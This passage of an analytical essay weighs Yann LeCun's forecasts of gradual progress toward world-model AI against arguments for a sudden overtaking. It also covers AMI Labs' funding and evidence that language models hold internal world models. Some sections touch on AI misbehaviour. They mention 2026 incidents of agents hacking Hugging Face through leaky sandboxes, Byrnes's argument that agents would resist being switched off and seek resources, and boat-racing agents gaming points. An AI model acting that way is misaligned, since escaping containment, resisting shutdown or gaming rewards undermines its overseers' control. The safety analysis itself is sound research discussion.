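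Since 2024, work on H-JEPA has begun to address planning at several levels, but memory and self-configuration have advanced much less. At this rate, a decade seems a reasonable, perhaps optimistic, guess for completing the whole list.

LeCun also estimated that matching the computing power of a human brain would take 100,000 to a million graphics processors, each drawing half a kilowatt to a kilowatt. That comes to between 50 megawatts and a gigawatt, while a brain runs on about 25 watts. He said new hardware would be necessary "if we want to make it ubiquitous". That need could slow the spread of human-level AI after someone builds it, but it doesn't show that building the first system must take long.

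### Why nobody would get far ahead

Fridman asked whether AI might have its own Manhattan Project, in which one country or company makes a decisive discovery first. LeCun thought not, because breakthroughs in AI spread quickly. His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. He said other people reproduced it within three months without particularly detailed information. Once a company knows something is possible, copying it is worth the time, and engineers who change jobs take what they know with them.

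This argument depends on rivals finding out that a method works, which in LeCun's account happens because someone deploys it. A laboratory that used a new system only for its own research could keep its lead longer. To copy the method, a rival also needs the computers and, for a robot, the recordings.

Even if LeCun is right about how fast ideas spread, it follows only that several companies will be near the front, not that the change will be slow. The spread of breakthroughs is a good reason to expect today's leaders to survive a change of paradigm. If anything, it is also a reason to expect a faster change, because the whole field could abandon language models very quickly if every large laboratory can copy a better architecture within three months.

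A three-month lead also matters more when progress is faster. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival leads by 2.5% of the last stretch to human-level AI if that stretch takes ten years, and by 25% if it takes one. LeCun's reassurance that nobody will get far ahead is supposed to support his forecast of gradual progress, but it therefore partly depends on that forecast.

### His forecasts since 2023

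LeCun has forecast both when AI will reach human level and when world models will replace language models. The earliest forecast below comes from The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"*. Tech Brew (2025) quotes a remark he made at an MIT symposium, and Fortune (2025) reports his estimate of how long world models will take to mature.

| When he said it | Forecast | Implied date |
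|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Human-level AI "clearly not in the next 5 years", with dog- or cat-like intelligence first | After 2028 |
| March 2024 | Human-level AI in at least a decade, probably much more | 2034 or later |
| January 2025 | Language models have three to five years left as the central component | 2028–2030 |
| Late 2025, at MIT | World models become the dominant architecture within three to five years | 2028–2030 |
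| By November 2025 | World models may take about a decade to mature | About 2035 |
| December 2025 | Near-human or perhaps dog-level AI in five to ten years at best | 2030–2035 |
| December 2025 | The same, if there is an unseen obstacle | 2045 or later |
| 2026, at Brown | At the very best, researchers are convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human level | By 2031 |

Between March 2024 and December 2025, LeCun's earliest date for human-level AI moved from 2034 to around 2030, while his most pessimistic estimate hardly changed. The shift may partly reflect different wording, because a machine only as intelligent as a dog would satisfy the later forecast.

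LeCun's fundraising at the time doesn't explain his more hopeful date very well. He was already giving language models three to five years in January 2025, when he still worked for Meta. He was more cautious in his Brown lecture, when he had his own company, than in the December interview.

The forecasts about replacement are harder to reconcile with gradual progress. If a system built around a world model first beat the best language-model system at some valuable task in 2027, and world models were dominant by 2030, the change would take about three years. That is slower than a sudden overtaking but much faster than gradual progress, which would take many years.

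LeCun's replacement dates are also somewhat in tension with what he said at Brown. Like language models, world models could become the dominant architecture while researchers are still unsure that they lead to human-level intelligence. But for that to happen by 2030, companies would have to move most of their AI work to a technology that, by his own estimate, might need another five years to mature. They would do that only if it were already better at that work.

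None of these forecasts has failed yet, because the earliest date in the table is January 2028, the start of the period LeCun gave at Davos. If language models are still at the center of nearly every leading system in early 2030, he will have been wrong that they would be replaced, whether or not human-level AI has arrived.

### From dog to human

LeCun also said in December 2025 that reaching the level of a dog is the hardest part. In his view, a machine that got there would have most of the ingredients of human intelligence, and language would be a small addition that existing language models might supply.

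If so, progress should be slow for a long time and then quick. If researchers reached dog level in 2035 and needed two more years to reach human level, anyone comparing these machines with people would see little to worry about for nine years. A dog cannot write a contract, fix a program or fill a dishwasher, so a dog-level machine might beat language-model systems at only a few kinds of paid work. Over the next two years, the new machines would catch up with language-model systems at most other kinds. This would meet the definition of a sudden overtaking even though research had advanced steadily.

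LeCun gave a single range of five to ten years for reaching near-human and dog-level intelligence, which makes sense only if he thinks the gap between them is small compared with the gap between today's AI and either one.

LeCun could reconcile the two claims in a few ways. The simplest is to say that "not an event" rules out only an overnight change. Over two years, engineers would have time to notice and correct problems. This is a fair reading of what he told Fridman, but two years would give regulators and workers much less warning than the word "gradual" suggests.

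Alternatively, having the components may be very different from having a finished machine. LeCun often compares AI with jet engines, where the basic idea came early but took decades of refinement to become as reliable as it is today. If AI follows the same course, reaching dog-level intelligence could be the hardest scientific step, and getting from there to human level could still take ten years of engineering. The comparison fits robots better than software, because a robot that breaks things one time in a hundred is useless in a kitchen, while people already use chatbots that make mistakes more often than that.

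The claim about dogs could also be wrong, because people differ from dogs in more than language. They plan years ahead, build tools and teach one another, and it is not obvious that a language module would add all of these abilities. LeCun told Fridman that intelligence is a collection of skills and that nobody can rank minds on a single scale. If so, "dog level" is not a definite point that a machine has to pass. Today's language models can prove theorems but have less physical sense than a dog, so AI has not so far matched the abilities of animals before gaining some human ones.

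The forecast of gradual progress is most convincing if progress is measured by products rather than by comparison with animals. A world model does not have to match a dog to be useful. It could do nothing except predict how a chemical plant will respond to a change in temperature, or which shape of aircraft part will be lighter. If companies pay for many narrow models like these, and each new one handles a slightly wider range of tasks than the last, progress will be visible long before a general machine exists. LeCun's company says it wants to build roughly this kind of business.

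### Leaving Meta

LeCun spent twelve years at Meta, five as founding director of its research laboratory, FAIR, and seven as chief AI scientist. By 2025 the company was focusing on language models under Alexandr Wang. Former employees told Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death" as Meta favored teams with commercial goals, and in October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs. LeCun confirmed on November 18 that he was leaving (Smith, 2025, *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*). A few weeks later he said that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative AI and that researchers had to leave it to work on world models.

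LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs and has kept his professorship in New York. The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, a French entrepreneur who sold an earlier startup, Wit.ai, to Facebook and then worked under LeCun at FAIR. LeBrun came from Nabla, which makes AI assistants for doctors. According to *Who’s behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ startup*, Nabla's board supported the move in exchange for "privileged access" to AMI's world models.

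NeuronFeed lists three other senior researchers at AMI Labs: Saining Xie, chief science officer; Pascale Fung, who leads research and innovation; and Michael Rabbat, vice president of world models. The company has offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore.

### A billion dollars for twelve people

In December 2025 AMI was hoping to raise €500 million. On March 10, 2026 it announced that it had raised €890 million ($1.03 billion). It had about twelve employees at the time, according to heise's *World model instead of LLM*, so the funding came to roughly $86 million per employee. *The entire industry is digging the same trench* (Knees and Holtermann, 2026) reports LeCun's remark that the people involved had taken to calling this a "coconut" round instead of a seed round, the usual term for a first funding round.

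Five investment firms, including Jeff Bezos's, led the round, and Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota also took part. The round valued the company at $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Including the investment, the valuation was about $4.5 billion, so the investors received roughly 23% of the company. VKTR noted that the company had no product or revenue and did not expect either soon.

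The well-informed investors in AMI Labs' funding round could have backed the company while thinking LeCun was probably wrong about the future. Suppose they want an average return of 20% a year over ten years. The company's expected value in 2036 then has to be about $28 billion. If replacing language models would make it worth $1 trillion, a 3% chance of success would be enough, though dilution from later funding rounds would raise that figure. The round shows that rich investors do not consider the idea hopeless, and it pays for several years of research.

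### What the company plans to sell

AMI says it wants to work first with manufacturers, biomedical companies and robot makers, and eventually to build a general-purpose world model for many industries. LeCun gave the example of searching aircraft component designs for improvements, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026). A job advertisement described models that plan sequences of actions, which might help a robot prepare parcels.

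Nabla, the first official partner, hopes to use AMI's models in medical software that US regulators could certify. Certification is difficult for language models because they sometimes make things up. Meta did not invest but was discussing a partnership in March, and LeCun suggested that AMI's models might one day run the assistant in Meta's smart glasses.

The company was less clear about timing. LeCun said in March that the first models would come "quickly", while LeBrun warned that getting from theory to commercial use could take years. Both could be true if the first models are for researchers. Sacra described the company as still doing basic research and intending to keep training on video before testing anything with industrial partners.

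Six months later, AMI was in much the same position. Rabbat told a conference audience in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans in public. This comes from ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report. Even Physicl, which supplies data for world models, apparently knew little about how its customers would use the data.

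This is weak evidence against LeCun. Nine months is a short time to build a new kind of AI, and LeBrun had said in advance that it would take years. The company's first year would look the same whether it was heading for gradual progress, sudden success or failure. The silence will be stronger evidence if it lasts until 2028, the earliest date in LeCun's forecast for replacing language models.

### Leaky sandboxes

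LeCun remains publicly unworried about AI's dangers. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview with Forlini (2026), he dismissed the year's incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and he blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. He also called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "completely deluded" about the danger.

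LeCun's lack of concern about these incidents depends heavily on his forecast of gradual progress. If AI improves slowly and many companies are at a similar level, each failure is a design fault that engineers can repair before the next model comes along, as they did with jet engines. The same incidents look much worse to someone who expects capabilities to jump, because there may be no time for repairs. LeCun's own claim about dogs gives some reason to doubt that progress will be gradual.

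LeCun repeated his case for world models in Seoul on October 12 and said that better system architecture and engineering could control the risks from agents, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

### The promise to publish

AMI said from the start that it would publish papers and release some of its code. Metavert quotes LeBrun as saying, "We think things move faster when they're open." This openness is partly self-interested, since a small company benefits if university researchers adopt and improve its methods.

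LeCun and his collaborators published a lot in 2026. LeWorldModel appeared in March, HWM in April and H-JEPA in October, with the proof about LeJEPA in between. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) noted that the papers from LeCun's circle in late May both strengthened the theory and showed how brittle current models are. Some of the published results are unflattering, such as the finding that a new background color can cause failures in the kind of model AMI Labs favors. Publishing them suggests that the company cares about more than its image.

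It is harder to say how much of this is AMI's work. LeCun still has a university post, and many of the experiments, including those with LeWorldModel, are small enough for a university group to run. A company with a billion dollars can afford experiments thousands of times larger, and these papers give little evidence of whether the method still works at that size. So far, AMI has been much more open about its ideas than about what it is building with them.

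AMI's researchers also explain the approach at conferences. In July, Fung spoke about the need for world models at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. In September, LeCun gave a long talk at ECCV, a computer-vision conference, arguing against predicting pixels. Competitors can learn what AMI believes from all this, but not whether its larger models work.

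According to ClawBeat, world-model companies are keeping quiet because they don't want to attract competitors while their products are at an early stage. LeCun argues that breakthroughs spread fast, but if the secrecy works, a useful result could stay inside one company for longer than the three months he gave for AlphaGo. Secrecy could also hide the intermediate steps that are supposed to make progress visible, so advances that looked gradual to AMI's staff might surprise everyone else.

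## The case for a sudden overtaking

LeCun expects people to see human-level AI coming for years. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects almost no warning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that a small group will develop a new kind of AI that looks unimpressive until two years, or much less, before it outperforms people at essentially everything. ("Foom" is slang for such a leap in ability.)

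Byrnes has in mind a "brain-like" AI that would use the learning algorithm of the human brain, which nobody has worked out yet. JEPA is at most related to this kind of AI, and Byrnes is not predicting that it will succeed. But much of his argument would apply to any AI that gets its abilities from learning and planning instead of from imitating human text.

### One design for every job

The argument starts from the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which Byrnes describes as about 100 million copies of much the same circuit. These circuits start out more or less random and learn almost everything they know. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte and also has to describe the rest of the body. Evolution had little time to change those instructions after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Yet humans invented farming, science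 and rockets with this one design, without any modification to it. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that language models lack it.

Succession depends most on how quickly such a system would spread from one job to the next. Companies that want AI to do a new kind of work now collect data for it and adapt the model, whereas a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot by practicing for a few hours. An AI that learned the way a person does would need no separate research program for law, programming or robot control, so it could go from its first valuable task to most valuable tasks about as fast as its copies could learn them.

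The brain is proof that such an algorithm exists, but it gives little indication of how hard the algorithm is to find. Byrnes himself points out that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and that the simulations based on them do nothing useful. The cortex may also work roughly as today's networks do, by building a large predictive model, while other parts of the brain supply what language models lack. In that case, researchers might be able to add the missing parts to a language model.

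Byrnes addresses the objection that someone would already have found an idea this valuable. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, but notes that some simple inventions, such as wheels on suitcases, came surprisingly late. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and whose proof might still turn out to be short and elegant. Alpöge and Claude have since found a proof that runs to 250,000 pages. A shorter one may exist, but for now the example suggests that some hard problems can be solved with an enormous amount of work, much of it by machines.

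### Thirty person-years

Byrnes guesses that it would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to get from the first results that look like a step towards general intelligence to an AI that far surpasses people. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast that assumes language models will reach that level, estimates that the same progress will take millions of person-years. The twelve people at AMI Labs in March 2026 could do 30 person-years of work in two and a half years, and a team of 60 could do it in six months.

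Byrnes's estimate is so low because he thinks the two kinds of AI learn differently. A language model gains a great deal of human ability early by imitating text, and developers then struggle to improve it further. An AI that doesn't imitate has to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes expects nearly all the difficult problems to come before anyone takes such a system seriously. Once it can reach human level without imitation, more training with the same method should improve it further, with very little extra research.

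Byrnes also thinks the new kind of AI would need very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming graphics card, though he expects researchers to use about ten of Nvidia's H100 chips. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and he expects the new AI to need less than a thousandth of what developers were using at that time. Ten H100s at full speed could do a thousandth of GPT-4's total, or 2 × 10²² operations, in a little over three weeks, close to the couple of weeks he has in mind.

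Until shortly before the end, Byrnes expects the new approach to look the way probabilistic programming (a method of writing statistical models as programs) looks today. It would do well on a few benchmarks and have some niche uses and enthusiastic supporters, but most people would ignore it. This description fits JEPA planners, which can push a block across a white background and usually fail when the background is a different color, but it also fits almost every method that never amounts to anything. JEPA's modest results are therefore compatible with a sudden overtaking but aren't evidence for one. If twenty approaches look equally marginal and one of them is going to win, each has a 5% chance.

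### Where Byrnes and LeCun differ

| | LeCun | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Can language models alone reach human level? | No | No |
| When something else might | Five to ten years at best, twenty or more with an unseen obstacle | "Probably 5 to 25 years" |
| Hardware to match a brain | 100,000 to a million graphics processors | About one gaming graphics card |
| The last stretch | Gradual | Two years or less |
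| Who gets there | Many companies at about the same time | Probably one small group |

LeCun and Byrnes roughly agree on when human-level AI will arrive but disagree about almost everything that happens just before it. Their estimates of the hardware it needs differ by a factor of at least 100,000. By LeCun's estimate, only a few companies and governments could afford to build it, while by Byrnes's, tens of thousands of groups could. LeCun is closer to Byrnes on the pace of progress than he sounds, though, because he thinks dog-level intelligence is the hardest step, which also implies quick progress from there to human level.

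Byrnes's forecast rests on his belief that language models will never reach human level themselves, which he states in the essay but does not defend. In February 2026, on Liron's podcast *Doom Debates*, he said he no longer uses the word "plateau" for their future, and admitted that they can now do more than he would have guessed earlier if pressed. He still thinks they struggle with anything far from what people have already written down. That view became harder to hold after the Riemann proof in November. If language models reach human level first, a better algorithm may still follow, but it will arrive in a very different world from the one Byrnes describes.

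### Ten thousand times more computing in one step

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a route to a sudden overtaking that doesn't require a secret as powerful as the one Byrnes imagines. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, and ChatGPT followed five years later. Alexander thinks scaling up took most of that time, and that the next architecture could largely skip this step because the data centers now exist.

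Suppose researchers demonstrate a new method on ten chips, and a large laboratory then runs it on 100,000, a 10,000-fold increase. With training runs growing fourfold each year, that increase would take more than six and a half years if the industry had to build the hardware along the way, but if the hardware is already in place, scaling up takes only as long as the engineers need to adapt their software.

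Alexander doesn't expect a sudden overtaking to cause a leap in what AI can do. He thinks the leading laboratories will avoid risky alternatives as long as language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects them to spend a few months trying every existing proposal, after which progress will resume at about the old rate. The core of the best systems would have changed completely within a year, but the same laboratories would still lead and customers might hardly notice.

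The stall that would set this off has not happened, but some laboratories are already looking for alternatives. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

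Alexander estimates how soon a new paradigm might arrive from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years will on average last about as long again. In its simplest form, the probability that a replacement comes within *t* years is

$$P(t) = \frac{t}{t+a}$$

For the transformer, nine years old in 2026, this rule gives a 25% chance of replacement within three years and 50% within nine. For deep learning as a whole, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. But the same rule also gives the transformer a 25% chance of lasting at least another 27 years. The rule uses no information about AI except a start date, so it does little more than give a reason not to rule out an early replacement.

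### Advantages that only show at scale

Small experiments may also hide how good a new method is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) examines an estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Experiments that removed the main innovations one at a time from small models accounted for less than a factor of 10. Other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of 10, leaving a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

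Many improvements help more in larger training runs, which is probably part of the reason a new architecture could overtake transformers suddenly. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes this pattern in language models. If a new architecture's advantage doubled with every tenfold increase in computing, one that only matched a transformer on a university's chips would be 64 times as efficient in a run a million times larger. Researchers who compared the two only on small machines would see no reason to switch.

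An advantage that grows with scale is probably the best reason to take an unimpressive prototype seriously. However, developers routinely train a method at several sizes and plot the trend, so they would notice an advantage that doubled with each step after two or three steps. The overtaking would surprise the leading laboratories only if they neglected the method entirely or if its advantage appeared abruptly at some size.

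Evidence from language models favors large companies over small groups. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that more training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Some companies had better methods of their own, but these mattered mainly for making smaller models cheaper. The study can't show what happens when somebody finds a new paradigm, because everyone used much the same one during that period. But it suggests that once a new method is public, the companies with the most chips will do best with it.

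### Language models that invent their successor

AI systems could also speed up the research. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now heads Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that a scaled-up language model might not be able to keep learning after its training ends, but could invent a way to do it, "because it's a researcher". Marblestone doubts this will happen soon, because he thinks language models will have difficulty producing ideas outside their own paradigm. Others in the field expect automated AI researchers within a year or two.

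Byrnes is doubtful too. In 2025 he grouped language models with other helpful research tools, such as Google and the programming library PyTorch. This already looks too dismissive, because a search engine could not have done Claude's share of the Riemann proof. Designing a learning algorithm differs from proving a theorem, since no proof checker can confirm that a new architecture will one day run a company. But researchers can at least test the architecture, and world-model experiments need little compute. LeWorldModel trains on one graphics card in a few hours, so agents with 10,000 cards could test about 10,000 variants in an afternoon.

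The agents would need a good way to tell which variant was best. The Push-T experiments showed that neither prediction error nor success in the standard test is a reliable guide, so agents that optimized either could produce thousands of apparent improvements without making a better model.

Waiting for experiments also limits the gain. If a team of twelve needs 30 months for Byrnes's 30 person-years, and spends a quarter of that time waiting for training runs, then agents that make everything else ten times as fast would cut the total to about ten months. Even infinitely fast agents could not cut it below seven and a half months. Still, with a reduction to ten months, rivals might miss a project they could otherwise have followed.

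Agents would speed up work on language models as well, so they don't clearly give a successor an advantage. The leading companies also own most of the agents, so if agents do find the next architecture, they will more likely do so at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google than at the obscure group in Byrnes's scenario.

### The slightly worse version

The best-known argument against sudden jumps comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of language models from human feedback. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so it will come first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world. By the time the incredibly intelligent one arrives, people will have lived with its predecessors for years.

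Christiano measures takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy. He expects world output to double over a four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Slow progress, measured this way, is compatible with a sudden overtaking. Language models could drive the economy for years while world models remain marginal, and a switch of the kind Alexander describes would not interrupt the trend. The "slightly worse version" of the new system would then be the old language model. Christiano's argument therefore counts much more against Byrnes's prediction of a leap in ability than against the idea that one architecture could quickly replace another.

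Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs an odd kind of bottleneck, one that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it below superhuman level through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. A comment under his essay suggests that efficiency could be the bottleneck. The first working version might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, and making it more efficient would take a while.

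According to three estimates that Byrnes collects in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the computing needed to train a language model to a given level halves every six to eight months. At a threefold improvement each year, the middle of that range, a thousandfold gap takes a little over six years to close. In a note added to his essay in July 2026, Byrnes says that much of this progress depends on language models' reliance on huge amounts of data and computing, and so is weak evidence about a brain-like AI. If he is right, there is no measured rate to use for a brain-like AI.

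The same commenter estimates how much extra computing it takes to get from a skilled human to far beyond the best one. In Go, he thinks, the answer is 30 to 300 times as much. For AI in general he expects slower returns near the top of the human range, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for every tenfold increase. The distance he considers in Go is 5.5 standard deviations, and at the slower rate it would take

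$$10^{5.5/1.2} \approx 38{,}000$$

times as much computing. This sounds like a recipe for slow progress. But if the skilled version needed only ten chips, 38,000 times as many would be 380,000 chips, and data centers of that size already exist. If the skilled version needed 100,000 chips, nobody could multiply that by 38,000, and progress would have to wait for better algorithms and more factories. Whether the last stretch is sudden depends heavily on how much computing the first capable version uses, and on this point Byrnes has an opinion about how the brain works but no demonstration.

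The commenter also expects developers to combine an early version of the new method with language models, or train it partly on human examples, because this would make it useful sooner. That seems very likely, since companies want revenue and the V-JEPA 2 paper already suggests attaching a language model so that people can state goals in words. Mixed systems would give the public a longer warning but make it harder to tell which method had replaced the other.

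### Data, infrastructure and a rising bar

A laboratory can quickly move its chips to a new method, but it may not have the data that method needs. Oliver Cameron, who co-founded the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to OpenAI's early language model from 2019. Reaching the next stage will take far more data, ideally first-person videos of ordinary tasks. Startups are paying people to strap cameras to their heads while they cook and do the laundry. If a successor needs a hundred million hours of such video, it will arrive gradually, no matter how many chips are available.

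A learner as efficient as a child would not have this problem, but so far, small amounts of data have produced only limited abilities. V-JEPA 2-AC needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings, but its encoder had first learned from a vast collection of internet video. The system also needed three goal pictures to pick up a cup and put it down somewhere else.

Infrastructure is less of an obstacle outside robotics. A company whose customers already use its models through a chat window or programming tool could put a different system behind the same interface. A new system for controlling robots needs robots to run on, and factories can't produce millions of them in a few months. This is a reason to expect a faster switch in desk work than in physical work, even though world models are likely to overtake language models in physical work first.

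Progress in language models makes a sudden overtaking by a new paradigm more likely. Byrnes notes that such a paradigm will struggle to attract attention or money until it can do something language models can't, and they can do a lot. The better they get, the longer a rival looks useless and the more capable it is when people finally notice it.

But language models also take longer to overtake if they keep improving. Suppose they score 20 on the valuable task they do worst and 30 on a typical one, and a rival that is equally good at everything gains 6 points a year. If language models stood still, the rival would need 20 months to get from its first win to winning at most tasks, which counts as sudden. If they gain 3 points a year, the rival closes the gap at half the speed and needs three years and four months. At the rate language models improved in 2026, a successor would have to improve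 extraordinarily fast to overtake them at most tasks within two years. Alexander's route avoids this difficulty because it begins with language models stalling.

### What a cost module leaves out

LeCun argues that his kind of agent would be safer than a language model because of how it chooses its actions. It would do nothing except search for the actions with the lowest predicted cost, within guardrails that its designers had set. If $\hat{s}(a)$ is the outcome the world model predicts for a plan *a*, *C* is the cost of that outcome and each $G_i$ is a guardrail, the agent picks

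$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; C(\hat{s}(a)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_i(\hat{s}(a)) \le 0 \text{ for every } i$$

A guardrail might limit the force a robot arm can apply near a person. On this view, the agent is controllable by design because it cannot choose a plan that breaks a guardrail.

The formula protects people only if *C* and the *G*s describe what those people want and the prediction $\hat{s}$ is right. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) concentrates on the cost. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity, and pleasure in human company and praise, but doesn't explain how to program any of them.

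Byrnes thinks the first group would work against human control. A robot that wants a full battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging, and a curious one has a reason to avoid people who might bore it. Removing these three drives would not solve the problem, because an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more resources.

He tries to work out what LeCun might have meant by the friendly drives. People could rate thousands of video frames by whether nearby humans seem happy, are praising the robot or are in pain. Developers would train a network on these ratings and fix it permanently inside the cost module. The network might give a perfect score to a room full of people whom the robot has strapped to beds and drugged until they thank it. The training frames would include nothing like that scene, so nobody can predict its score.

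Search makes such mistakes much more likely to matter. Suppose a planner compares 9,000 unrelated plans that are all equally good, and the cost module's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. The planner will pick the plan the module overrates most, by about 3.8 points on average. This error grows when the planner considers more plans or stranger ones. Guardrails have the same weakness if a trained network has to judge whether a plan violates them.

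One reader pointed out that in LeCun's design the cost module would probably look at the world model's embeddings instead of raw video. Byrnes answered that this might help a little but raises another problem, because the cost module has to stay fixed while the embeddings change with further learning. According to the mathematics of LeJEPA, training recovers the true variables only up to a rotation, even under ideal conditions. After retraining, the number that used to measure a cup's tilt might therefore measure a mixture of tilt and position, and a fixed rule about tilt would then apply to that mixture.

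Another commenter suggested slowing the world model's learning so that people and safety checks could keep up, and training separate networks to translate its predictions into text. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes further changes to the design. These ideas seem worth trying, but an agent that hardly updates its model of the world for years would lose much of its supposed advantage over a language model.

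Marblestone, unlike LeCun, thinks the comparison favors language models. He told Transformer that because they learn from an enormous sample of human writing, they start with something fairly close to ordinary human values, which developers can then adjust. Agents that learn only from rewards have no such starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The language-model agents that misbehaved in 2026 show that training on human text does not guarantee good conduct, but nobody has yet built a JEPA agent capable enough for a fair comparison.

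LeCun's plan to fix such faults one by one works only if progress is gradual. Byrnes wants researchers to solve the cost problem before they make these agents powerful, because otherwise someone could publish a recipe for a capable agent before anyone knows how to build a safe one. He accepts that a solution probably exists, since people have innate drives and are often kind.

The speed and route of the change would also affect what governments could do. If Alexander is right, the decisive training runs will take place in a few very large data centers, which inspectors can find. If ten chips are enough, inspectors won't be able to find the runs, and the safety of the first system will depend on what its developers already know about writing cost functions. Developers could start learning now, at little expense. For example, researchers could forbid a small planner such as LeWorldModel to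 push the block across a line, then count how often it chooses a plan that crosses the line after its own model predicted that it wouldn't. A high count would be a good reason to doubt that guardrails make an agent controllable, though a low count would be little evidence about a much more capable agent.

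## The case that language models absorb world modelling

LeCun and Byrnes expect something other than a language model to reach human-level intelligence. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful about the current architecture and defended it in a debate with LeCun that The Decoder covered. If Brown is right, language-model systems may learn to predict the physical world themselves and not need to be replaced.

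Language models could absorb world modelling in three ways. They may already have learned world models from text, video generators that work much like language models may become world models, or developers may add a predictor such as a JEPA to a language model. In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) expects the path from language models to world models to be "gradient ascent, not a discontinuous jump", meaning a series of small improvements.

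### A board inside a text predictor

The best-known evidence that next-token prediction can produce a world model comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs they trap. Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without any information that a board existed. They then used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from the numbers inside a network. The probes identified whether each square was empty and, if not, whose disc it held, with an accuracy above 99% according to Dubois.

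A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal numbers to represent a board with one disc flipped. According to *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), this reliably changed the moves that the network predicted. Othello-GPT had apparently learned to represent the board because doing so helped it predict the next move.

Larger models also show traces of internal world models. Linear probes can read the locations of places and the dates of events from Meta's Llama-2, and *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for the spatial layout of objects. Dubois concludes that LeCun confuses a language model's interface, which consists of tokens, with its internal representation, which can be much richer.

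These results are good evidence against the claim that a system trained on tokens can represent only tokens. But most of them concern the present state of something, such as where a city is or where a disc lies. Planning also requires a model of what happens next. A robot can know where a cup is without being able to predict what will happen to it when pushed.

Dubois also argues that a language model meets the formal definition of a world model. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the resulting state is the text with that token added. This is correct but proves very little, because it guarantees only the prediction that adding a token makes the text one token longer. Any information about cups in the model affects which token it outputs, and Dubois accepts that this selection is part of the agent's policy rather than the state transition.

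### Why a capable agent needs a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that reliably achieves long goals must have an internal model of its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that a machine could act intelligently without one, because the world is its own best model. A programming agent works partly this way when it runs the tests after every change, but the proof implies that it could not reliably achieve long goals by this means alone.

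Their theorem concerns an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most *n* subgoals, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

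For example, if a shove tips a cup with probability 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.34 of the true probability for an agent that can handle 5 subgoals, within 0.10 for 50 and within 0.03 for 500. The more subgoals an agent can handle, the more accurate its model has to be.

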